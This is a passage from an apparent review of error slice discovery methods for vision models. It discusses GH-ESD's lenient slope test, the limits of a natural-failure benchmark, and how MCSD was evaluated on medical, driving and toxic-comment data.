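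Zhang and colleagues' method, GH-ESD, includes a test of whether errors become more common as objects fit a description better. A vision-language model rates the fit from 0 to 1, and the test uses only objects rated above 0.5. Because these include objects the detector got right, GH-ESD is less likely to report a weakness of the whole group on the basis of a few similar errors.

The test is fairly lenient. It fits a line to the errors within a window that slides along the ratings, and accepts the description if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2. Some windows may hold as few as five objects, and with many small windows, some are likely to show a steep rise by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires both statistical significance and a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between ratings and errors.

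Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 42 expert-labelled failure types is closer to ordinary use than dcbench or SpotCheck, because the detectors' mistakes were not planted. But the team compared GH-ESD only with HiBug, HiBug2 and an adapted version of FACTS on this benchmark, so the results don't show whether Domino, PlaneSpot or Spotlight would keep their rankings on natural failures. They had also corrected all other mistakes, which left few stray errors that could form a misleading slice.

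Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on natural errors in medical images, driving scenes and toxic comments. They judged the slices by their compactness and by the model's performance on them. A slice can do well on both measures and still consist mostly of errors from a group that the model usually handles well. Ruling that out requires describing the slice and measuring performance on new examples that fit the description, as Johnson and colleagues did.
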